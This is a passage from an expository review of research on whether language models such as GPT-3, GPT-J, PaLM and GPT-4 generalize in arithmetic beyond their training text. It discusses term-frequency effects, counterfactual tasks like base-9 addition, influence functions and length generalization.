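*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) treats basic arithmetic the same way. It describes answering new sums as extrapolation beyond the training data, but attributes success to a test distribution that the developers anticipated and that matches the training set. On this account, a sum can be new to a model and still come from the same distribution as its training examples.

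The coverage argument also leaves out one way pretraining helps. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, broad pretraining helps both by covering more inputs and by teaching a model representations it can reuse. If GPT-3 had learned a reusable way of representing numbers, it might handle sums unlike any in its training text. A test of fresh three-digit sums can't show whether it did, because a model could pass either by blending similar remembered sums or by learning a general rule. A model that has learned the rule should do better than one that blends remembered sums when the sums are longer than any in the training text.

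### Out of which distribution?

Researchers often report that language models generalize out of distribution, including in arithmetic. These reports can be correct without weakening the coverage argument, because they may define "out of distribution" relative to a different reference distribution.

*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) trained models on addition using three-digit sums such as 100 + 200 = 300. One of its "cross-distribution" tests used sums in which at least one number had two digits, such as 50 + 170 = 220. Another used three-digit numbers with a four-digit answer, such as 500 + 600 = 1100. Both tests fall outside the training set for addition, but the models had already been pretrained, and 50 + 170 is not an unusual sum on the web. The tests therefore measure how well a model extends what it learned from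 the three-digit examples, not whether it can go beyond everything it has seen.

Liang and colleagues state their reference distribution explicitly. In their example, a model learns to translate from English to French and from French to German, then combines these steps to translate from English to German. The combined task is out of distribution relative to the single steps in the training data. The same task would be familiar to a model trained on the web, which has many texts in both English and German.

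"Out of distribution" can also mean different from the pretraining text. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compares models with the Pile, a large public collection of text they were pretrained on, and calls its translation test out of distribution relative to the Pile. This is closer to the meaning required for the coverage argument, but it doesn't settle how different a test has to be from the pretraining text to qualify.

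In older research, a classifier trained on a fixed list of categories could be tested out of distribution with a category missing from the list. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, argues that this doesn't work for models with very large training sets, because nobody can list all the categories in their training data. The paper defines the term relative to each model, so the same picture could be out of distribution for one model but not for another. Likewise, 50 + 170 can be out of distribution for a model trained from scratch on three-digit sums, but not for GPT-3.

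### Can any result count against the argument?

A defender of the coverage argument could explain away any success. If a model adds in base 9, they could point to web pages about number bases. If it applies an operation invented yesterday, they could say that the inventor presumably described it in familiar words. But if any resemblance to the web counts as having seen a task, the argument would be unfalsifiable, because no correct answer could show generalization beyond the training distribution. It also wouldn't explain how GPT-3 differs from a lookup table.

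The opposite claim, that language models genuinely reason, has a similar problem. Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that this claim cannot be refuted while the training data stay closed, because outsiders cannot check whether an apparently new proof was already in the training text. He asks developers to publish the training code, the model, the full record of the conversation and, most importantly, the training data in a searchable form. He names IBM's Granite models as an exception to the usual secrecy about data.

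Mossel's demand also applies to anyone who says that a model merely retrieved its answer, since that is also a claim about the training text. But searchable data would not be enough, because, as Mossel notes, the same content could appear in other words or another language, and a search might miss it. Someone would also have to decide how similar a passage must be to count as the same task.

Researchers have proposed several measures of similarity, and arithmetic shows their limits:

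- *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) measures originality as the share of short word sequences in a model's output that never occur in its training data. By this measure, a correct answer to an unseen sum could look original even if the text explained exactly how to work it out.
- *Generalization v.s. Memorization* compares a model's predictions with those of a simple statistical model built from the pretraining text. One version finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the text and predicts whatever followed it there. On an unseen sum, it would have to fall back on a shorter run, perhaps only the second number, and could easily give the answer to a different sum. It therefore makes a useful baseline for pure lookup.
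- *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares meanings instead of exact words, which could catch sums in prose. The paper warns that its scores are relative indicators and cannot identify memorized content.

To test the coverage argument, its proponents would have to specify the training text, including any used after pretraining, and which of the four things in the table counts as "seen". They would also have to set a similarity threshold before the test and state what result would prove them wrong. The narrowest version, that GPT-3 could add only those numbers whose sums it had seen in one of the two searched forms, is testable and false, because GPT-3 solved at least 80% of the unmatched problems. The version about the procedure is far more plausible, but OpenAI's search could not test it.

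Zeng and colleagues show how an experiment can meet these conditions. Their filter kept 45.1% of the documents. As described, it would let through a sum written entirely in words, so the text may not have been completely free of arithmetic. They trained their models on 10,000 additions and subtractions of single digits, leaving out every problem that contained zero, except as the last digit of an answer such as 10. The models learned to solve new problems of the kind they were trained on, but none could solve problems with zero, whether or not it had been pretrained on language.

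When just 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, the model pretrained on filtered text got more than 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90% right. A model without language pretraining needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. This fits the coverage argument, since the models needed examples of zero before they could use it. But pretraining on text with almost no arithmetic reduced the number of examples needed, so it helped in some way other than covering the test.

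The largest models in the main experiments had 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size. Two models with a billion parameters also failed on zero, after the researchers replaced their familiar digits and signs with new symbols. Zero is also a harder test than a new pair of ordinary numbers. When the researchers left out other digits in turn, the models did best on those in the middle of the range and worst on zero and nine, perhaps because a middle digit has more neighbours to interpolate from. The experiment shows that small models can fail when a number is missing from their training, but not that GPT-3 needed to see each sum it solved.

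OpenAI would have had to remove the sums and the explanations of carrying from GPT-3's training text and train the model again to test its arithmetic in the same way. An easier test uses the fact that some numbers are much more common in text than others. If a model's arithmetic depends on how often particular numbers appeared in its training text, the model should do better on sums with common numbers than on equally hard sums with rare ones.

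## Does accuracy follow what the training text contains?

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training text, so outside researchers could not compare the model's accuracy with how often each number appeared in that text. They instead studied smaller models whose training text was public.

### Common numbers and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three models from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models and their data. The models were GPT-J-6B, with six billion parameters, and two versions of GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion. EleutherAI had trained all three on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of mostly English text from 22 sources. The researchers counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile. This count is the number's term frequency.

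They then asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50, which made 5,000 problems for each operation. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the second numbers. They summarized the results as a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

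With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on problems with the first numbers most common in the training text than on those with the least common, so it must have solved at least 77.6% of the first group and at most 22.4% of the second. It did much better at addition, with 88.2% accuracy and a gap of 16.8 points. The smaller models were less accurate overall, and they too succeeded mainly with the more common numbers.

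The researchers also counted how often two numbers occur within five words of each other. When they ranked problems by how often the first number appears near the correct answer, the multiplication gap rose to 89.9 points. This measure comes closer to counting solved problems, but it also includes dates, prices and other text where the two numbers appear close together.

GPT-J-6B got only 1.6% of the additions right without examples, but 88.2% with two. Two solved sums could hardly have taught it to add, so most of the improvement looks like task recognition, meaning that the examples made clear what kind of answer to give. In a harder version, the researchers replaced "plus" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Even with 16 examples, it got only 26.2% of these additions right, and its gap was 38.5 points.

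Razeghi and colleagues concluded that evaluations of reasoning are hard to interpret without the pretraining data. They also criticized OpenAI's search for exact copies of sums, because accuracy can depend on much simpler statistics, such as how often a single number occurs. This is a fair criticism of the search, but a model can be sensitive to frequency without looking up answers. A pupil who has practised the 12 times table more than the 17 times table may make fewer mistakes with the 12 times table, while using the same method for both.

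### Frequency or difficulty?

Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. This could explain an accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers, however large the gap is. Suppose a model always multiplies correctly when the first number has a single digit and always fails when it is larger. If the ten single-digit numbers are also the ten most frequent, the gap will be 100 points, even though frequency did not cause the model's failures.

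Comparing neighbouring numbers removes part of this problem. GPT-J-6B was more than 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common but has the same number of digits and is almost the same size. But 24 may also be easier to multiply by, because it can be split into smaller factors, such as 12 and 2, while 23 is prime. A stronger test would compare many pairs of numbers that are equally hard to multiply by but differ in frequency.

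The researchers also tested conversions between units of time, such as years to months, where the multiplier is always 12. With 16 examples, GPT-J-6B got 56.7% of the year-to-month conversions right. The gap was 58.7 points when they ranked the problems by how often the number appears near the word "year". Fixing the multiplier removes one source of difficulty, but small numbers of years are still easier to convert. For decades to years, the gap disappeared once the prompt had eight examples, and accuracy reached 99.6%. That conversion only requires adding a zero, so the model could apply a simple enough rule to common and rare numbers alike.

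Another possible cause is tokenization, the way a model's software divides text into tokens. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists it with corpus frequency as something arithmetic tests have to control for. It cites Singh and Strouse (2024), who found that how a leading model's tokenizer splits numbers affects the model's accuracy and the pattern of its errors. The answers in the multiplication test run up to 4,950, so some may be harder to produce because of how the tokenizer splits them.

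Even the "rare" numbers in the multiplication test occurred millions of times in the Pile. The test compared more common numbers with less common ones, so it could not show what happens when a number is missing from the training text, as zero was in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that other factors may explain the correlation. They suggest that equal accuracy on common and rare problems may be necessary, though not sufficient, for crediting a model with reasoning. That condition seems too strict unless the problems are equally hard, because people who understand multiplication also make more mistakes with 87 than with 10.

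### How the gap changes with training and size

EleutherAI later built a set of models for studying questions like this. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained half of them on the Pile and half on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly as many as GPT-3, in the same order as the other models in its half. The researchers saved 154 copies of each model during training, so they could compare its accuracy at each stage with the numbers that had appeared in its training text by then.

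The multiplication test was repeated on the models trained on text with duplicates removed. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, when the prompt contains four examples.

| Training steps | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
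| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap grew from 13.2 to 75.6 points in the largest model, but only from 2.8 to 8.6 in the 160-million-parameter model. Biderman and colleagues describe an abrupt change after 65,000 steps, when a correlation between frequency and accuracy appears in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The change looks more gradual in their multiplication figures, because the gap in the largest model had already reached 47 points by then.

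The gap may be smaller in the small models because they rarely got anything right, which is a simpler explanation than larger models depending more on frequency. A model that fails or solves every problem has no gap, so the gap can only be large when a model solves some problems and not others. The Pythia results show that larger models mastered the problems with common numbers first. Because the models were trained on the same text in the same order, differences in training data cannot explain why the larger ones did better. But the common numbers were also the easier ones, so the results do not separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty.

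Changing how often a number appears in the training text would show whether frequency itself affects accuracy. The same researchers ran this kind of experiment on gender bias. They went back to a point late in the training of several models, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished the training again. This reduced the models' bias on a test that links pronouns to occupations. Their arithmetic study only measured correlations, but a similar experiment could add text containing a rare number such as 87 and check whether multiplication by 87 improves.

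### PaLM's accidental translations

Briakou, Cherry and Foster, researchers at Google, did carry out an experiment of this kind for translation in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023). PaLM could translate, as it could do arithmetic, although nobody had deliberately given it examples. The researchers asked whether its training text had contained examples of translation by accident. They call the unintended presence of text in two languages "incidental bilingualism".

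Researchers searched PaLM's training text for passages that combined English with any of 44 other languages. One program labelled the language of each token, and another compared the meanings of sentences to find translations. About 1.4% of the passages contained two languages, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. The text contained more than 30 million translation pairs. French, German, Spanish and Italian had over a million each, and every other language had at least thousands. PaLM had therefore been trained on translations for all 44 languages, even when a test prompt included none.

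In PaLM's training text, one of the most common labels before a translated sentence was the name of its language followed by a colon, as in "French:". Researchers usually prompt language models to translate in the same format. The translations in the text were good enough to train a conventional translation system. A system trained on 3.3 million of its French–English pairs scored 37.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard training set scored 38.1.

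To test how much these examples mattered, the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM with one billion and eight billion parameters. They trained some on a sample that kept the original proportions of English, other languages and translations. For others, they replaced the passages containing translations, about 0.5% of the training examples, with other bilingual text. They then replaced all the bilingual text. The table shows the average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

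| Training text | 1 billion, zero-shot | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, zero-shot | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Without detected translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Without detected bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

Removing the translations lowered the smaller model's zero-shot score of 12.5 by 7.4 points, or 59%. The larger model's score fell by only 1.8 points, about 8%, though it fell by 3.0 when the prompt contained five examples. The researchers also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on text filtered to be almost entirely English. It scored 17.3 in the zero-shot test, and its ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet. The researchers suggest that larger models make better use of sparse or weak clues, such as foreign text that the filters missed and similarities between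 languages.

This is the closest parallel to the argument about arithmetic, because the researchers tested two of its steps directly. They found examples of the task in the training text, and removing them made the models worse at it, which supports both steps. But a model may not need all the practice it has had. The larger model kept most of its ability without the translations the researchers could detect, so finding a million solved sums in GPT-3's training text would not show how badly GPT-3 would add without them.

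Nobody retrained the full PaLM, which was more than 60 times the size of the largest model in the experiment. The effect shrank as model size increased, which suggests that PaLM relied less on explicit translations, but two sizes are too few to extrapolate reliably, and the researchers thought the larger model was probably undertrained. Their filter also worked only on whole sentences, so word lists and shorter translations could have remained in the training text.

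Translation requires thousands of separate facts that no rule supplies, such as that the French word "chien" means "dog", while the method of addition can be explained in a paragraph. If the explanations of carrying remained in the training text, removing every solved sum might therefore harm arithmetic less than removing every translation would harm translation. It might harm arithmetic more if models need many examples to make use of an explanation.

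### Common and rare versions of one task

Difficulty is easier to control when a task has a common version and a rare version that require almost the same work. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both versions of such tasks. They expected models trained to predict web text to do better on tasks that appear often in that text, even when the rare ones are no harder. The prompts explained which version to use. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

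| Task | More common version | Less common version |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a linear function | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Decode a message with shifted letters | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form a word from other words | Use their first letters: 76% | Use their second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
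| Sort numbers | Descending order: 80% | Ascending order: 82% |

The first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears on many web pages. The second has no special meaning. Given an input of 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 for the temperature formula, but answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the other. The two formulas produce different answers from the same input, so one set of answers might have been more familiar to GPT-4. The researchers therefore ran another version in which both formulas had the same correct answers, and GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and 0% on the rare one.

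This is stronger evidence than the gap between common and rare numbers, because the two formulas need the same operations on similar fractions. GPT-4 may also have memorized temperature conversions or learned a special routine for them. A model with a reliable general method for multiplying by a fraction and adding a number should have got at least some of the second set right.

The sorting results also support the frequency explanation. In C4, a public collection of web text, alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as its reverse. For numbers, descending order is mentioned only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 handled both about equally well, so reversing an order is not always hard for the model.

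Frequency does not explain every score. In the code that moves each letter a fixed number of places, a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues point out that a shift of 13 is most common in online forums, while shifts of 1 and 3 are most common in explanatory text. GPT-4's training text may have contained more explanatory text. McCoy and colleagues had to use public collections such as C4 as a guide because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training text.

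The models answered without a long written calculation, unlike later systems such as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI trained o1 through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to write out intermediate steps before answering. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of o1. It scored about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task they repeated, including the two linear functions, where it also used almost the same number of tokens for both versions.

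Some differences returned on harder tests. When all the words in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare at least the second letters, it was much better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on shifted messages also depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% when the answer was an unlikely string of words to 92% when it was a likely one. Even when o1 was about equally accurate on the common and rare versions of a task, as it was for first and second letters, it sometimes needed far more tokens for the rare version.

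The failure on the rare linear function was therefore not a permanent limit of language models. But a frequency effect may not be visible when scores are near perfect, so equal scores on an easy test do not show that the effect has gone. The o1 preview is also an old system by now, and these results do not show how much frequency matters in its successors. Counterfactual tasks, such as addition in base 9, use a similar method to test whether a model has learned a general rule.

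### Do influential documents contain answers or methods?

Counting numbers and tasks shows which problems a model solves, but not which training documents helped it solve them. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to identify those documents. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining text. Each document had 512 tokens, for a total of about 2.5 billion.

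Ideally, they would have removed one document, retrained the model and measured the change in its answer, then repeated this for every other document. Since this would be impossibly expensive, they used influence functions to estimate the change:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L is the prediction penalty on the document, and f is the log-probability of the model's answer. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the rate of change with respect to each weight, and H describes how the slope of the training penalty changes as the weights change. The formula estimates how counting the document slightly more in training would change the model's weights, and how that change would affect the answer's log-probability. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

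The researchers applied this method to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions for each model. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving a simple equation, and the models wrote out their steps. The factual questions included the height of the world's tallest mountain.

The researchers looked for the answer to each question in the 500 most influential documents. They found the answers to factual questions 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, even when they counted answers whose steps were spread over several documents.

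In part of the sample, the researchers did find results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that did not reach the top 500. A document containing "7 − 4 = 3" might exist, for example, without having much influence on how the model solved (7 − 4) × 7.

The most influential documents often showed similar calculations with different numbers. For the slope questions, many contained the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), in mathematical notation or in computer code. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others. This pattern was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked mathematical but required no reasoning.

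These findings suggest that accuracy depends more on whether the training text contains the operation and the procedure than on whether it contains the exact problem. The models still depended on text about the same kind of mathematics, so the findings are evidence of local generalization, not of an ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. They are also compatible with number frequency affecting accuracy, since a model may apply a general method more accurately to numbers it has seen more often.

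The models may instead have relied on rare documents that contained the answers but were missing from the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they did find were clearly relevant and partly because the sample contained answers that had little influence. They chose mathematical tasks on which each model got at least 80% right, so their findings may not apply to tasks on which the models are less accurate. They also ignored the later training on instructions, which could have included worked mathematics.

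### Tracing answers through open training data

More recent tools can search a model's entire training text, including text from the later stages of training. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes one for the OLMo models, which the research institute Ai2 publishes with their data. The tool highlights parts of a model's answer that match the training text and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, about 1,800 times as many tokens as Ruis and colleagues sampled from Cohere's data. With a model like this, outsiders can look for a particular sum without relying on the developer's search.

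Finding the same words in the training text doesn't show that they caused the model's answer. A model could calculate that 556 + 497 = 1053 even if its training text contains that sum. A search can cover all the text, and an influence function can estimate what a document contributed to the answer, so the two methods complement each other.

Two studies used open training data to examine how frequency affects factual knowledge. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared OLMo 2 models' answers with counts of people, places and other entities in their pretraining data. It attributes differences in how the models handle logically equivalent facts to how often those entities appear. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared term counts with the internal structures that OLMo and GPT-J use to represent facts, and found hints of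 the pretraining data in those structures. This suggests that frequency can affect how a model stores information as well as how often it answers correctly. Neither result necessarily applies to arithmetic, because a sum can be worked out from a rule, unlike most facts.

Recent models make so few mistakes on simple sums that their accuracy can differ only slightly between common and rare numbers. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), OLMo 2 7B got 99% of additions right, and two Llama 3 models from Meta got all of them right. None of these pretrained models had extra training for arithmetic. Even if all of OLMo 2's errors involved the rarest tenth of the numbers, it would still get 90% of those problems right, assuming each tenth had equally many problems. Its gap could therefore be at most 10 points, compared with GPT-J-6B's gap of 16.8 points on addition in 2022. Perfect scores on simple sums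 do not show whether frequency still matters in harder calculations, where models make enough mistakes for a gap to appear.

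## Have models learned a general rule for arithmetic?

A pupil who knows the rule for column addition can add numbers of any length, including lengths never practiced in class. The rule also works in other number bases if the pupil carries when a column's total reaches the base instead of ten. It is the same in a bare sum and in a word problem. If a model has learned the rule, its addition should also work with longer numbers, other bases and word problems, and researchers have tested all three. Others have looked inside models to see how they arrive at an answer.

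GPT-3 answered 80.4% of three-digit additions correctly but only 9.3% of five-digit ones, which suggests that it had not learned a general rule. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many long sums its training text contained. In later experiments, researchers chose the training problems themselves, so they knew which lengths were new to the model.

### Short problems in training, long ones in the test

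Length generalization means solving longer instances of a problem than those in training. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied it with two tasks that, like column addition, can be solved by carrying information from one step to the next. In the parity task, a model reads a string of zeros and ones and decides whether the number of ones is odd or even. A person can do this from left to right while remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even, just as someone adding two numbers in columns only has to remember whether to carry a 1. In the other task, the model follows a short computer program line by line and gives the final value of a variable, true or false.

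The researchers fine-tuned models from Google's LaMDA family, ranging from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on strings of 10 to 21 digits and tested them on strings of up to 40. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the training lengths and much worse beyond them, and the largest model did little better than the smallest. The same happened when models trained on programs of 3 to 8 lines were tested on programs of up to 19.

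In a further experiment, every string had 30 digits and only the number of ones varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100% within that range and did no better than guessing outside it, even though the strings were no longer. The researchers inferred that the models were counting all the ones at once and matching the count to an answer, instead of keeping track from left to right. With that method, learning that 12 ones make an even count doesn't help a model classify a string with 22 ones.

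Anil and colleagues also trained models to write out intermediate steps, which they call a scratchpad, but this did not solve the problem. When a string was too long, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which a shorter string would also have required.

Showing the steps in the prompt worked much better. The researchers turned parity into a story about people who either flip a coin or leave it alone, starting with heads up. They gave a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a few solved examples without changing its weights. In one case, examples with three flips each were enough for it to write a correct 20-step solution. The table summarizes their ratings of each method.

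| Method | Familiar lengths | Longer problems | Improves with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Examples in the prompt | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and examples | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and written steps | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Examples and written steps | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| All three | Near-perfect | Near-perfect on some tasks | Yes |

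Combining all three methods helped with the coin task but not much with the programs. Anil and colleagues suggest this is because the original model was already good at the coin task but had to learn to handle the programs through fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning with worked examples in each prompt, the model's error rate on the coin task stayed roughly constant from step to step. A person who knows a rule but sometimes slips would show the same pattern. With a 1% chance of error at each step, 82% of 20-step solutions would be right, but only 37% of 100-step solutions. Falling accuracy on longer problems therefore does not prove that a model lacks the rule. However, the prompt had supplied the procedure, and the model only had to repeat it more times than the examples did.

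### A model that ignores the thousands

In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested length generalization on addition. They trained a tiny transformer from scratch on 10,000 three-digit additions, about 1% of those possible. It got almost 100% of new three-digit sums right, which no lookup table of its training examples could have done, but it scored zero on sums with longer numbers.

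Its mistakes followed a pattern. For 1349 + 2705, it answered 1054, which is the correct answer to 349 + 705. The researchers compared its answers with a formula for every pair of numbers below 10,000, or 100 million pairs, and found that they matched throughout:

answer = (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000)

Here "a mod 1000" means the last three digits of a. A model trained on multiplication behaved the same way. It gave 32,768 as the product of 3128 and 4256, but that is the product of 128 and 256.

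So the model had learned an exact rule, but not the rule for addition. The two rules agree on every three-digit sum, so both fitted the training data, as in the toy example of sums below 100. The thousands digit was always zero in training, so the model didn't need to use it. It would be wrong to conclude from the score on new three-digit sums alone that the model could add, or from the score of zero alone that it had memorized its examples.

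Such rules can be quite robust for numbers no longer than those in training. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000, then tested them on three-digit sums with the largest possible carry in every column. With four numbers, random sampling produces such a sum only about once in 9,300 tries, yet the model got 95.17% right. With two numbers, where such carries are common, it got 99.99% right. These tests changed the density of the examples, whereas the longer numbers in Xu and colleagues' test lay outside the support of the training distribution.

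Web text contains numbers of many lengths, so training on it encourages a model to use a thousands digit. The model would be more likely to make mistakes with numbers whose lengths are rare in its training text, and no one has a formula that predicts those mistakes.

### Changing how models represent numbers and positions

Transformers' difficulty with longer sums may come partly from how they represent the order of tokens. Absolute position encoding gives each place in the input its own code, so a model trained only on short sums has never learned to use the codes for later places. Relative position encoding represents the distance between tokens instead, so more of what the model has learned may carry over to longer sums.

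According to Xu and colleagues, Jelassi and colleagues (2023) improved generalization to longer sums by switching to relative positions, and by adding selected longer problems to the training data. Xu and colleagues also cite Qian and colleagues (2022), who found that marking each digit's position explicitly did not effectively solve the problem. Xu and colleagues doubt that any of these fixes is reliable while the cause of the failure remains unclear. Anil and colleagues had tried padding short strings so that the model encountered the same positions as in long ones. This helped, but their models still did badly on long strings.

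Another idea is to have the model write the answer in reverse. A language model writes from left to right, so it normally has to produce the leading digit of a sum before it has written the digits that determine the carry. If it writes 1054 as 4501, it can start with the units. Lee and colleagues (2023) reported that this format made addition easier to learn, and Xu and colleagues used it for that reason. But when Zhao and colleagues trained models to add four numbers, the models learned faster with answers in the normal order.

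Changing the training process may improve results. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, a 2025 paper by Lee, Cai and colleagues that Zhao and colleagues cite, models train repeatedly on their own answers. If a model needs this kind of training to extend a rule from short sums to long ones, then it did not learn the general rule from the short sums. Its success would still show that the network can represent a much more general rule than the one it first learned.

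### Addition in base 9

Addition in base 9 works as it does in base 10, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 48 and 25, a person adds 8 and 5 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. They write 4, carry 1, and then add 4, 2 and 1 to get 7, so the answer is 74.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) call this a counterfactual task, meaning a familiar task with one of its usual conditions changed. They tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. The prompts named the base.

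A model could fail because it had overlooked the instruction, so the researchers added a comprehension check. They asked for the whole number after a given one in the same base. In base 9, for example, the number after 38 is 40. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without step-by-step reasoning, and the last column shows the check for base 9.

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 | Check in base 9 |
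|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 | 77.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 | 47.5 |
| PaLM 2 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 | 53.5 |

GPT-4 passed the check 90% of the time but got only 23.4% of base-9 sums right, so misunderstanding the base explains little of its failure. The evidence is weaker for Claude and PaLM 2, which failed about half the checks. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. This looks like another effect of frequency in the training text.

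Prompting GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy in base 9 to 38.6% but lowered it in base 8 to 60.2%. The gap between base 10 and base 9 was wider for longer numbers. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% on two-digit numbers to 83.4% on four-digit numbers in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9.

Worked examples made a much larger difference. GPT-4 got 48.1% of the base-9 sums right with one example in the prompt, 79.7% with four, and 88.4% with sixteen. Wu and colleagues emphasize that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. But there are 5,184 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so sixteen examples could not have supplied many of the answers. GPT-4 seems to have already had most of what it needed to add in base 9, but an instruction alone was not enough to get the model to use it.

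Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap might arise because arithmetic in the other bases is harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 requires an extra symbol. People would probably also be slower in an unfamiliar base, though Wu and colleagues expect they would answer correctly given enough time. The researchers also point out that base 9 does appear on the web, so the models might have done even worse in a base they had never encountered.

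Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. In their tests, models usually scored above chance on the changed versions of tasks, and models that did better on the familiar version usually did better on the changed one too. GPT-4's results show that it had no rule for addition that worked equally well in every base. These results are weak evidence about current models, because the o1 preview had already largely closed similar gaps on other tasks.

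### Arithmetic without zero

A new base changes the rule but keeps the digits familiar. Zeng and colleagues instead kept the rule the same and left zero out of the training problems. Small models could not handle zero until the researchers added examples of it.

The symbol 0 made up 2.5% of the tokens the models learned to produce, in answers such as 10. The training problems also included 1 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 4, where the running total passes through zero. Yet models that had learned to solve such problems could not answer 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0. Over 50,000 training steps, accuracy on ordinary problems reached its ceiling, while performance on problems like these two showed no sign of improving.

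This failure is similar to that of the model that ignored the thousands. In both cases, a digit was used in a way that never occurred in training, and the rule the model had learned gave it no suitable meaning there. The test is demanding because nothing in the training data defined zero as a number to be added, so a person would also have to guess from the pattern.

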